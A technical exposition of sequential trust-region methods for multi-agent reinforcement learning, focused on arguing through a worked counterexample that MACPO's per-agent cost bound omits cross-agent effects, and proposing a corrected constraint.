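At the crossing, the joint cost advantage of both cars going is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The first car's decision to go raises the expected cost from 0.25 to 0.5, so its term is 0.25. The second car's decision raises it from 0.5 to 1, so its term is 0.5. Reversing the order swaps the two terms but doesn't change their total.

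The lemma's proof uses only the definition of an average, so it doesn't need the assumption, made by some other multi-agent methods such as QMIX, that the joint value function can be built from individual agents' values in a particular way. Kuba and colleagues state the lemma for a shared reward, but it also holds for any cost, including one that one agent causes and another bears. The first agent's term in the decomposition is the marginal cost advantage, which MACPO uses for every agent's costs regardless of the order.

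### The sequential surrogate

To get from advantages to a surrogate, average each term over the current policy's states and the new policies' actions:

$$L^m(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{1:m-1}, \bar\pi^m) = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}^{1:m}\sim\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{1:m}}\big[A^m(s, \mathbf{a}^{1:m-1}, a^m)\big].$$

By the lemma, these sequential surrogates add up to the joint surrogate. The surrogate for agent $m$ depends only on that agent and the agents before it, so an algorithm can choose the new policies one at a time.

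In the two-agent game with $k = 0$, the joint surrogate of 0.09 for raising $p$ and $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6 splits equally, with 0.045 from agent 1 in the start state and 0.045 from agent 2 in the state after entry. The order of the agents doesn't affect the split, because only one agent has a real choice in each state. The joint surrogate understates the true rise by 0.009. Dividing it doesn't correct this error, because the error comes from how often the agents reach each state, and the decomposition deals with how their actions combine within a state.

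An agent that keeps its current policy has a term of exactly zero, whatever the earlier agents have done. Combining the decomposition with the single-decision-maker bound, and using the fact that KL divergences add across agents, gives for a cost

$$J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \le J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L_C^m(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{1:m-1}, \bar\pi^m) + \kappa\, D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^m \| \bar\pi^m)\Big], \qquad \kappa = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

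Kuba and colleagues prove the version for rewards, in which the penalties are subtracted and the inequality is reversed. Each agent then picks the policy that maximises its own bracket. Keeping the current policy would make the bracket zero, so the maximum is never negative and the return never falls. A cost budget is harder to divide because the agents' brackets all draw on the same slack, the budget minus the current cost, and an early agent can use up slack that a later one needs.

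### Carrying earlier changes forward

Computing $L^m$ directly would seem to require a separate critic for each group of agents. Kuba and colleagues avoid this with an identity that needs only the joint advantage and the recorded actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}^{1:m}\sim\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{1:m}}\big[A^m\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\big(r^m - 1\big)\prod_{j=1}^{m-1} r^j \; A_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a})\Big], \qquad r^j = \frac{\bar\pi^j(a^j\mid s)}{\pi^j(a^j\mid s)}.$$

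The running product of ratios gives a recorded joint action more weight if the earlier agents have become more likely to take their own actions in it. Suppose both cars at the crossing now go with probability 0.6. The first car's term is 0.05, and the second car's is 0.06 because the first car now goes 60% of the time. The total is 0.11, exactly the rise from 0.25 to 0.36. Without the product, the second car's term would also be 0.05, and the total would be 0.01 too low.

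The "minus 1" removes what earlier agents have contributed. Without it, the second car's value would be 0.11, which is the total for both cars. The subtraction doesn't affect the gradient, because the part it removes doesn't depend on agent $m$'s new policy, but it matters when an algorithm compares a predicted cost with a budget.

The practical scheme, a sequential update, works as follows:

- Run the current joint policy and estimate the joint advantage at every recorded step.
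- Draw a random order and update the first agent.
- Multiply each recorded advantage by that agent's probability ratio, and update the next agent using the result.
- Continue until every agent has been through one update, then collect new data.

Kuba and colleagues developed two versions for rewards. HATRPO (Heterogeneous-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation) gives each agent a TRPO step with its own limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence. HAPPO instead gives each agent a step of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs less computation than TRPO. PPO replaces the KL limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to push a probability ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

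With exact advantages and the full penalty, the sequential scheme never lowers the return. If every update order has a fixed positive probability, every limit point is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone. HATRPO and HAPPO only approximate that scheme, and even a true equilibrium can have a low return. In *ACPO*, Matsunaga, Na and colleagues (2026) use a game with three actions in which matching pairs earn 5, 10 or 20 and any mismatch loses 20. If both agents start with probability 0.6 on the first action, sequential updates settle on the pair worth 5, where neither agent can switch alone without causing a mismatch.

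Matsunaga and colleagues divide the gradient of the joint return instead. Each agent's policy and critic take the earlier agents' action probabilities as extra input, so all agents can update at once. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that a tabular version reaches the best joint policy. To run such a policy, however, each agent needs copies of the earlier agents' policies or estimates of their action probabilities.

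### What goes wrong with independent ratios

Many algorithms skip the running product. Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) use only the agent's own probability ratio and update all agents from the same data. (IPPO's critics use local information, while MAPPO's use the global state.)

Kuba and colleagues give an example in which separate updates like these lower the expected reward. Two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with variance 1 and means −0.25 and 0.25, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. A KL limit of 0.5 allows each mean to move by up to 1. If each agent assumes the other stays put, agent 1 does best to raise its mean to 0.75 and agent 2 to lower its mean to −0.75. Each agent's surrogate predicts a gain of 0.25, but the expected reward falls from −0.0625 to −0.5625. If agent 2 instead updates after agent 1 and accounts for its change, agent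 2 raises its mean to 1.25 and the expected reward becomes 0.9375. The same problem arises for a cost equal to the negative of this reward: both surrogates predict a decrease, but the separate updates increase the expected cost.

In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023) explain why TRPO's guarantee doesn't hold when agents use independent ratios. The guarantee applies to the ratio between two joint policies in a fixed environment, but with independent ratios, each agent's environment changes because the other agents' policies change. Sun and colleagues recover the guarantee by bounding the change in all the policies together. Clipping can enforce this bound if the clipping range accounts for the number of agents.

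The number of agents matters because each pair can contribute error. For two agents, the error from leaving out the product term is proportional to the product of their changes, so it is small when both changes are small. But $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If every pair interacts in a similar way, keeping the total error constant while doubling the number of agents means roughly halving each agent's change. This is broadly consistent with Sun and colleagues' experiments, in which the best clipping range depended strongly on the number of agents. Success with a small team is therefore weak evidence that the same clipping range will keep a larger team within budget.

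### One batch of data for several updates

A sequential update normally uses one batch of data for all $n$ agents. By the time the last agent updates, the others have changed their policies, but the recorded states and estimated advantages still reflect the old joint policy. Running new episodes after every update would fix this, but with the same total number of episodes, each agent would have only $1/n$ of the data.

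Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters*, show what the old data do to the guarantees. If agents update in turn using a simple surrogate based on the original advantages, the error bound for agent $i$ includes

$$\frac{2A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j<i}\alpha^j,$$

where $\alpha^j$ is the largest total variation distance that agent $j$ has moved in any state. Agent $i$ can't reduce this term by taking a smaller step. A similar analysis of HAPPO produces terms of the same kind. HAPPO's guarantee for the whole team survives, but one agent's update can undo part of what earlier agents gained.

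Their algorithm, A2PO (Agent-by-agent Policy Optimization), recalculates the advantages before each agent's update:

$$\hat{A}_t = u_t + \sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\lambda\min\big(1, r_{t+j}\big)\Big)u_{t+k}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the temporal-difference residual and $r_{t+j}$ is the probability ratio between the partly updated team and the original one at step $t+j$. This is generalised advantage estimation with weights that account for how the agents already updated will behave at later steps. Capping the weights at 1 limits their variance.

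In the two-agent game, suppose agent 2 updates first and raises $q$ to 0.6. Entering now leads to an expected cost of 0.54, but the original advantages still imply the old value of 0.45. A2PO's formula, with $\lambda = 1$ and the old critic, gives 0.495, which corrects half of the error. The cap causes the remaining error. If agent 1 updates first instead, the formula doesn't help agent 2, because the team now reaches the state after entry more often but A2PO still takes its states from the original data.

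Collecting new data after each agent's update also corrects the state distribution. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this, so each agent trains on the states that the partly updated team visits. In the two-agent game, this would raise agent 2's share from 0.045 to 0.054, which supplies the missing 0.009.

Xie and colleagues study teams of language models that take turns writing into a shared text, one agent per step. For $n$ agents, each with a KL limit $\delta$, they derive a penalty proportional to $n^2\sqrt{\delta}$ with old data and $n\sqrt{\delta}$ with new data. The old-data penalty grows with the square of $n$ because the second agent faces one earlier change, the third faces two, and so on. For five agents, the penalties are 15 and 5 times the same constant. Their method, TeamTR, scored 7.1% higher on average than the single-agent and sequential methods they compared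 it with.

These penalties are upper limits on the error, though, and the difference between them may not match the difference between the actual errors. Kuba and colleagues' bound also uses old data, and if each agent's largest KL divergence over all states stays within a fixed limit, its penalty grows only linearly with $n$. The bounds that Wang and colleagues compile are loose too. For the move to 0.6 in the two-agent game, they allow errors of 4.0 for MAPPO, 2.6 for HAPPO and at least 2.2 for A2PO, although the cost of a run cannot exceed 0.9.

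### The variance of ratio products

The running product is right on average, but it gets noisier with every agent. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, give its exact variance when the agents act independently:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\prod_j r^j\Big) = \prod_j\big(1 + \operatorname{Var}(r^j)\big) - 1.$$

In the earlier case of twenty agents that each move from 50–50 to 60–40, a single agent's ratio has variance 0.04 and the product of all twenty ratios has variance 1.19.

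The growth can be far worse in training. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) measured the variance of HAPPO's reweighted advantages on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. They scaled the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 for the first agent in the order, but by the last agents, the highest variance was around 100 for an eight-agent ant and over a million for a 17-agent humanoid. They also constructed a game in which the average ratio under the new policies grows at least as fast as $1.5^{m-1}/2$. Shared advantages are part of the cause, because if a recorded joint action turned out well, every agent makes its own part of it more likely, and the ratios grow together.

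Le and Ta cap the whole product at 1. This keeps the variance near 1 for every agent but biases the surrogate, which adds a term to the error bound for each pair of agents. Their capped version of HATRPO beat the original in all nine robot tasks. In a StarCraft II battle with 27 agents, capped HAPPO avoided the instability of the original HAPPO, though MAPPO did slightly better. With three agents or fewer, the differences were negligible.

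These tests measured reward, and the bias may be a bigger problem for costs. At the crossing, if the first car has raised its probability of going to 0.6, capping the product reduces the second car's term from 0.06 to 0.05, the same value as without the product. If the first car has instead lowered its probability to 0.4, the capped estimate is 0.04, which is correct. In this example, the cap removes the correction only when the danger has risen.

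Zhao and Li recommend dropping other agents' ratios and including those agents' rewards in the advantage instead. They prove that both approaches can give the same expected gradient at the start of an update, when all ratios equal 1. In a 20-agent test game, the approach based on ratios had up to nine times the variance. Their analysis covers a single decision step in which the algorithm differentiates all the ratios together, whereas HAPPO treats the earlier agents' ratios as fixed numbers. By the time a later agent updates, those ratios no longer equal 1 and reflect how the earlier agents' policies have changed. After the first car has moved to 0.6, the crossing cost has slope 0.6 in the second car's probability. The product of the ratios gives this slope, while the second car's own ratio with the original advantages gives 0.5. Whether the more accurate slope is worth the extra noise depends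 on the number of agents and how strongly their actions interact.

### Sharing a KL limit

HATRPO gives every agent the same KL limit $\delta$, so the joint policy can move by up to $n\delta$. Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, fix the total instead and let agents have different shares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^i \| \bar\pi^i) \le \delta_{\text{total}}.$$

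The greedy method, HATRPO-G, computes a trial update for each remaining agent and divides the update's predicted gain by its KL divergence. The agent with the highest ratio updates first, the method subtracts that update's divergence from the total allowed KL divergence, and the process repeats. The other method, HATRPO-W, calculates a utility $U_i$ for each agent and sets its share of the total to $\max(0, U_i/\lambda - 1)$, so agents with low utility may get nothing. It adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in advantage estimation, until the shares add up to the total.

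Final performance improved over HATRPO by 25.2% with the greedy method and 22.5% with the weighted method, but the greedy method's results had a 39% larger standard deviation. In the weighted method's formula, Shek and colleagues define $U_i$ as the agent's average advantage under its policy before the update. With exact advantages, that average is zero for every agent, so the formula as written doesn't distinguish between them.

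For small steps, HATRPO's update formula implies that an agent's predicted gain is proportional to the square root of its KL limit, $g_i\sqrt{2\delta_i}$, where $g_i$ measures how steeply the surrogate rises relative to KL divergence. If the agents' gains add up, the best split of the total KL limit gives each agent a share proportional to $g_i^2$. A single TRPO step on all the policies together would produce the same split.

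Dividing the limit by reward alone can make a cost budget harder to meet. In the two-agent game, the reward depends only on agent 1's decision to enter, so a reward-based split would give agent 1 the entire limit. Agent 1 could then move about 1.4 times as far as under an equal split, and each extra entry exposes agent 2 to more cost. A constrained algorithm would have to set the shares using both the reward and cost surrogates.

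## The per-agent surrogate cost: the claimed bound and the term it leaves out

MACPO adds cost budgets to the sequential update. Gu and colleagues keep the sequential surrogate for the reward, so each agent's update accounts for the agents that have already changed. For the costs, they use a simpler surrogate that depends only on one agent's own new policy. They claim that every agent then stays within every budget after every update.

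This claim is wrong because the bound behind it has no term for how one agent's small change can push another agent over its budget. Nobody seems to have published this objection, so we derive it here from the paper's definitions and give a counterexample and a corrected bound.

### The definition and the lemma

For agent $i$'s $j$-th cost, the per-agent surrogate cost is

$$L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) \sum_{a^i} \bar\pi^i(a^i \mid s)\, A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, a^i).$$

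The states come from the current joint policy, and the marginal cost advantage averages over the other agents' current policies, so the only new policy in the formula is agent $i$'s.

Gu and colleagues' lemma uses this surrogate to limit the true cost of a new joint policy $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ in which any number of agents may have changed:

$$J^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \le J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^h \| \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma M^i_j}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

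where $M^i_j$ is the largest absolute value that the marginal cost advantage takes for any action of agent $i$ in any state.

The lemma accounts for the other agents' policy changes through the sum of KL divergences, which depends only on the size of those changes. A change that makes agent $i$ safer therefore adds as much to the bound as an equally large change that endangers it.

If the lemma were true, an agent could check its own budget using only its own cost advantages and its own probability ratio. It could leave out the noisy running product of earlier agents' ratios, and its place in the order wouldn't affect its surrogate. Each agent would also need to predict only its own costs. Gu and colleagues conclude that if all the agents change little enough, each can improve its policy by considering only its own surrogate return and surrogate costs.

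### The theoretical algorithm

Gu and colleagues build a policy iteration procedure on the lemma. It assumes exact advantages and works as follows (we number the agents by their place in the update order):

- Compute the joint reward advantage, every agent's cost advantages, and the penalty coefficients: $\nu^i_j$ for each cost and $\nu = 4\gamma \max|A_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}|/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the reward.
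- Draw a random order of the agents.
- For agent $m$, compute a limit $\delta^m$ on how far it may move without endangering the other agents' budgets, according to the lemma.
- Among the policies within that limit, keep those that also satisfy agent $m$'s own budgets. These form its safe policy set.
- From the safe set, pick the policy with the highest sequential reward surrogate minus $\nu D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^m \| \bar\pi^m)$, then go on to the next agent.

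The limit $\delta^m$, which Gu and colleagues call the radius of the KL constraint, is the smallest value of

$$\frac{c^l_j - J^l_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) - L^l_j(\bar\pi^l)}{\nu^l_j} - \sum_{u<m} D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^u \| \bar\pi^u)$$

over all other agents $l$ and their costs $j$. The surrogate $L^l_j$ is zero for an agent that has not updated yet. The formula takes the slack that each of the other agents has left, converts it into KL divergence at the rate $\nu^l_j$, and subtracts what earlier agents have used.

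Agent $m$'s own budgets give the other condition for the safe set:

$$J^m_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + L^m_j(\bar\pi^m) + \nu^m_j \sum_{l \le m} D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^l \| \bar\pi^l) \le c^m_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

(The printed algorithm multiplies the earlier agents' divergences by those agents' own coefficients. The proof uses agent $m$'s coefficient, as the lemma requires, and we follow the proof.)

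According to the resulting theorem, the return never falls and every true cost stays within its budget at every iteration. A comment in the pseudocode permits an unsafe starting policy, but the theorem requires a feasible one, because it also covers the initial policy and because the first agent's limit can be negative from an infeasible start.

### The step that fails

The lemma's proof starts by applying the TRPO bound for a single decision-maker to agent $i$'s cost, with the whole team treated as that decision-maker. The team chooses a joint action, so both the surrogate and the penalty coefficient in the bound must use the joint cost advantage $A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a})$.

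Gu and colleagues write the marginal cost advantage $A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, a^i)$ in both places. They then note that its average over the new joint policy depends only on agent $i$'s new policy. This is true only because they have already substituted a function that doesn't depend on the other agents' actions. The remaining steps, which replace total variation with KL divergence and split the KL divergence among the agents, are correct.

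The notation makes the mistake easy to miss because the cost in MACPO's model, $C^i_j(s, a^i)$, depends only on agent $i$'s action. The cost advantage also includes later costs, which depend on every agent's actions, as in Gu and colleagues' own red-light example.

The joint surrogate minus the per-agent surrogate is the cross-agent term:

$$X^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}\big[A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, a^i)\big].$$

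For small changes it is approximately

$$X^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \approx \sum_{m \ne i} \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) \sum_{a^m} \big(\bar\pi^m(a^m \mid s) - \pi^m(a^m \mid s)\big)\, A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, a^m),$$

where $A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, a^m)$ is agent $i$'s joint cost advantage averaged over the current policies of all agents except $m$. It measures how much agent $m$'s action adds to agent $i$'s cost. What the approximation leaves out involves products of two or more agents' changes.

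The cross-agent term is linear in the other agents' changes, whereas the KL penalty is quadratic. If another agent halves its change, the effect on agent $i$'s cost halves but the penalty falls to a quarter. For a small enough change, the penalty can no longer cover the effect. This happens whenever the other agents' changes raise agent $i$'s cost to first order while agent $i$ keeps its policy. (We assume that the current policies already give some probability to every action concerned, as neural-network policies normally do. Otherwise the KL divergence itself can grow linearly.)

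A quadratic penalty is sufficient in the TRPO bound because the surrogate has the correct slope in every direction, so only second-order errors remain. The per-agent surrogate has the correct slope with respect to agent $i$'s own policy, but its slope with respect to every other agent's policy is zero.

The penalty coefficient has a related problem. It uses the largest marginal advantage, which can be much smaller than the largest joint advantage when other agents mostly determine agent $i$'s cost.

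Gu and colleagues don't make this substitution when they prove that the return never falls. They apply the TRPO bound to the joint reward advantage and then use the advantage decomposition. This argument is sound for one iteration that starts from a feasible joint policy. To repeat it, the next iteration must also start from a feasible policy, and the cost claim is needed to guarantee that.

### A counterexample

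The two-agent game from earlier shows the failure in numbers. As before, $p$ is agent 1's probability of entering, $q$ is agent 2's probability of acting riskily after entry, and $k$ is what agent 2 pays for being careful. We now set the reward for entry to 1 and $k$ to 0.98, so agent 2's own choice hardly matters, and start from $p = q = 0.5$. Agent 2's true cost is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.98) = 0.4455.$$

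The value of the state after entry is 0.99, and agent 2's two cost advantages are:

| State | Action | Joint cost advantage | Agent 2's marginal cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | agent 1 enters | +0.4455 | 0 |
| Start | agent 1 stays out | −0.4455 | 0 |
| After entry | agent 2 acts riskily | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| After entry | agent 2 acts carefully | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Averaging over agent 1's current policy removes agent 1's effect. The largest marginal advantage is 0.01, so the lemma's penalty coefficient is $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.01 = 3.6$.

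Suppose agent 1 raises $p$ to 0.55 and agent 2 keeps its policy, so agent 2's surrogate is zero. The true cost rises by 0.0446 to $0.9 \times 0.55 \times 0.99 = 0.49005$. Agent 1's KL divergence is 0.00503, so the lemma's upper bound on the rise is $3.6 \times 0.00503 = 0.018$. The actual rise is about two and a half times that bound.

Smaller steps make the comparison worse:

| New $p$ | Actual rise in cost | Rise the lemma allows | Ratio |
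|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0891 | 0.0735 | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.0446 | 0.0181 | 2.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.00891 | 0.00072 | 12 |
| 0.501 | 0.000891 | 0.0000072 | 124 |

The inequality fails for every new $p$ between 0.5 and about 0.62, where agent 1's step is small. At larger $p$, the lemma holds because the quadratic penalty is large enough to cover the effect.

The failure is easy to see when $k = 1$. Agent 2 then incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does, so its marginal advantages and the penalty coefficient are all zero. The lemma would imply that no change to the joint policy can raise agent 2's cost. But that cost is $0.9p$, and agent 1 can double it from 0.45 to 0.9 by always entering.

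### The algorithm breaks a budget

The theorem could still be true despite the false lemma if the algorithm never took the steps for which the lemma fails, but in this game it does take such steps.

With $k = 0.98$ as before, a budget of 0.446 for agent 2 leaves slack of 0.0005. If agent 1 updates first and raises $p$ by $x$, its reward surrogate is $x$. The largest reward advantage is 0.5, so the reward penalty coefficient is 180, and the KL divergence for a small change from 0.5 is about $2x^2$. Agent 1 therefore maximises $x - 360x^2$, which gives $x = 1/720$, or about 0.0014. The size of the reward does not affect $x$, because it multiplies both terms.

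This step is allowed because agent 1's KL divergence is 0.0000039, below the limit $\delta^1 = 0.0005 / 3.6 = 0.00014$. Agent 2 then keeps $q = 0.5$, because its policy doesn't affect the reward and any change would incur a penalty. Reversing the order gives the same result.

The new true cost is

$$0.9 \times \left(0.5 + \tfrac{1}{720}\right) \times 0.99 = 0.4467,$$

which exceeds the budget of 0.446. The algorithm has broken the budget in its first iteration from a feasible start, with exact advantages and exact optimisation. By the lemma's accounting, agent 1's step used up 0.000014 of agent 2's slack. It actually raised the cost by 0.00124, about 89 times as much.

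The next iteration can't proceed. If agent 1 goes first, its KL limit is negative and no policy qualifies. If agent 2 goes first, it has to cut its predicted cost by 0.00074 including the penalty, but it can cut it by at most about 0.000003. Agent 2 could get back within budget by lowering $q$ to 0.418, but the algorithm would never accept such a large step. The guarantee of rising reward therefore covers no updates after the first iteration.

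The overshoot is only 0.0007 because the theoretical algorithm takes tiny steps. The practical version of MACPO keeps the per-agent surrogate but replaces the penalties with a limit on the average KL divergence. With a limit of 0.01, agent 1 could raise $p$ by 0.21 in a single update. That would raise agent 2's cost from 0.4455 to 0.635 while its surrogate stayed at zero.

The failure also doesn't depend on $k$ being close to 1. At $k = 0$, agent 2 has full control over its cost after entry. Its largest marginal advantage is 0.5 and its penalty coefficient is 180. At $p = q = 0.5$, its cost is 0.225, so a budget of 0.2251 leaves a slack of 0.0001. The algorithm then lets agent 1 raise $p$ by 0.00053, which increases agent 2's cost by 0.00024, more than twice the slack. With the larger coefficient, the problem appears only when the slack is smaller.

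For the same reason, correcting the coefficient alone isn't enough. With $k = 0.98$, the largest joint advantage is 0.4455, which gives a coefficient of 160.4 instead of 3.6. Agent 1 could then raise $p$ by 0.00125, which would bring the cost to 0.4466, still over budget. More generally, suppose a step of size $x$ raises the cost by $gx$ and the algorithm deducts $2\nu x^2$ from the slack. For any $\nu$, a step whose deduction equals the slack exceeds the budget if the slack is below $g^2/(2\nu)$.

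Collecting new data after each agent's update wouldn't help either, because agent 1 may well update first, when the data are already up to date. The missing information is how agent 1's action affects agent 2's cost, which agent 2's marginal advantage doesn't contain however recent the data are.

### When the lemma holds

The lemma is correct if the other agents keep their policies fixed. They are then part of agent $i$'s environment, so agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem in which its marginal cost advantage is the exact advantage. The TRPO bound for that problem is the lemma with the other agents' KL terms equal to zero. The per-agent surrogate therefore works for predicting how a change in an agent's own policy will affect its own cost.

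The lemma also holds when the other agents can't affect agent $i$'s later costs, because the joint and marginal cost advantages are then equal and the cross-agent term is zero. This would be true, for example, of robots in separate rooms, each with a limit on its own energy use. But agents in such a system have no safety problem that requires coordination.

Many real systems lie somewhere in between, with weak links between agents, and there the size of the error depends on the strength of the links. Let $b$ be the most that the other agents' actions in one state can change the expected discounted value of agent $i$'s next state. Then

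$$X^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \le \frac{b}{1-\gamma} \sum_{m\ne i} \alpha^m,$$

where $\alpha^m$ is the largest total variation distance that agent $m$ moves in any state. This follows because shifting probability $\alpha$ between actions can change an average by at most $\alpha$ times the range of the values, and the visitation frequencies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the game, entering leads to a discounted value of 0.891 and staying out leads to 0, so $b = 0.891$. When $b$ is close to zero, the lemma can still fail, but by very little per unit of change. The sum has a term for each other agent, so many weak influences can still add up.

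### Later papers that rely on the guarantee

*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, introduced MAFOCOPS, a simpler alternative to MACPO that solves each agent's constrained update without second-order approximations. The paper uses the same surrogate, and its appendix also replaces the joint cost advantage with the marginal one.

Their version of the bound differs in that it uses the sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, which halves the penalty coefficient, and puts the new policy first in the KL divergence. Halving the coefficient widens the gap. When agent 1 moves to $p = 0.55$, the bound on the rise is 0.009, about a fifth of the actual 0.0446.

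Zhao and colleagues use the guarantee to compare algorithms. They say that MACPO and MAFOCOPS limit the worst-case constraint violation, while it is unknown whether MAPPO-Lagrangian does. MAPPO-Lagrangian, also by Gu and colleagues, replaces hard constraints with a penalty on cost. Zhao and colleagues also take the better results of MACPO and MAFOCOPS on a robot-hand benchmark as evidence that such a limit matters. With the lemma as it stands, however, none of the three algorithms has an established limit when several agents change together. The difference in results must have another explanation, such as how strictly each algorithm enforces its predicted costs.

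The claim also appears in surveys and recent work. The 2022 review of safe reinforcement learning by Gu and colleagues repeats that MACPO theoretically satisfies the constraints at every iteration. *SafeDiSTL*, from October 2026, says the theoretical procedure has cost-feasibility bounds "under its assumptions". It attributes the gap between theory and practice to sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches, none of which occur in the counterexample. Zhao and colleagues cite the 2023 journal article by Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, for the lemma, which suggests that the journal version still contains the result.

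Experiments could easily miss the problem, because the counterexample requires an agent that can raise a cost it doesn't incur itself. In the robot benchmarks, several agents control parts of the same body, and Zhao and colleagues note that the benchmarks they use return only one cost. If all the agents incur the same cost, an agent that makes that cost more likely has a positive marginal advantage for it, so the agent's own constraint limits the move.

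### A corrected bound

To repair the lemma, we keep the joint cost advantage and split it among the agents with the decomposition that MACPO already uses for the reward. Let $L^{i \leftarrow m}_j$ be the sequential surrogate for the effect of agent $m$'s change on agent $i$'s $j$-th cost, given the changes of the agents before $m$ in the order. The bound from the previous section, applied to every cost of every agent, gives

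$$J^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \le J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \Big[ L^{i\leftarrow m}_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{1:m-1}, \bar\pi^m) + \kappa^i_j\, D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^m \| \bar\pi^m) \Big], \qquad \kappa^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max_{s,\mathbf{a}} |A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s,\mathbf{a})|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

MACPO's lemma omits the terms with $m \ne i$. If agent $i$ comes first in the order, its own term is exactly the per-agent surrogate, and the other surrogates add up to the cross-agent term.

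The algorithm changes accordingly. Agent $m$ may now choose only policies that satisfy, for *every* agent $i$ and every cost $j$,

$$J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \sum_{l \le m} \Big[ L^{i\leftarrow l}_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{1:l-1}, \bar\pi^l) + \kappa^i_j\, D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^l \| \bar\pi^l)\Big] \le c^i_j.$$

These conditions replace both the agent's own-budget condition and the KL limit $\delta^m$. The reward objective remains the same.

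The theorem then holds, again with exact advantages and a feasible start. An agent that keeps its current policy adds zero to every sum. The first agent can therefore keep its policy, because the current costs are within budget. If agent $m$ satisfies all the conditions, agent $m+1$ can also satisfy them by keeping its policy, so every agent has at least one allowed policy. After the last agent's update, the left-hand side is the corrected bound on the true cost of the new joint policy, so every true cost is within budget. The return can't fall either, for the same reason as in the scheme without budgets.

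In the example with $k = 0.98$ and a budget of 0.446, agent 1's effect on agent 2's cost is $L^{2\leftarrow 1} = 0.891x$, and the coefficient is 160.4. Agent 1 must satisfy

$$0.891x + 160.4 \times 2x^2 \le 0.0005,$$

which gives a largest rise of about 0.00048. The largest rise that is truly safe is $0.0005/0.891$, or about 0.00056. The next table compares this with the other rules:

| Rule for agent 1 | Largest permitted rise in $p$ | Agent 2's true cost after it |
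|---|---|---|
| MACPO's lemma | 0.0083 | 0.45292 |
| MACPO's lemma with the joint coefficient | 0.00125 | 0.44661 |
| Corrected bound | 0.00048 | 0.44593 |
| Worst-case cross-agent term | 0.000056 | 0.44555 |
| True cost, if it were known | 0.00056 | 0.44600 |

(Under the first rule, agent 1 stops at 0.0014 because of the reward penalty.)

The "worst-case" row shows a simpler repair. It keeps the per-agent surrogate and the joint coefficient but replaces the actual cross-agent term with the upper bound $\frac{b}{1-\gamma}\sum_{m\ne i}\alpha^m$. Agents then need to know only $b$, and don't have to estimate their effects on one another. In this game, the repair permits a step only a tenth as large as the truly safe one, because the bound assumes that agent 1 can affect agent 2 at every time step, when agent 1 can do so only once. The repair also restricts agents that are making others safer.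 It may still be a reasonable choice for weakly linked agents.

### What the correction costs

The main drawback of the corrected bound is that it requires more constraints. Suppose ten agents have one cost each. In MACPO, each agent's update has one constraint on a predicted cost, plus a single KL limit in place of constraints on the other agents' costs. Under the corrected rule, each update has ten constraints on predicted costs, so a full round of updates has 100 instead of ten.

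The agents also need each other's cost advantages during training, and the noisy running product of probability ratios now multiplies cost estimates as well as reward estimates. But they don't need new critics, because MACPO's practical algorithm already trains a state-value network for each agent's costs. The temporal-difference residuals from these networks estimate joint advantages, so the corrected surrogates can reuse them.

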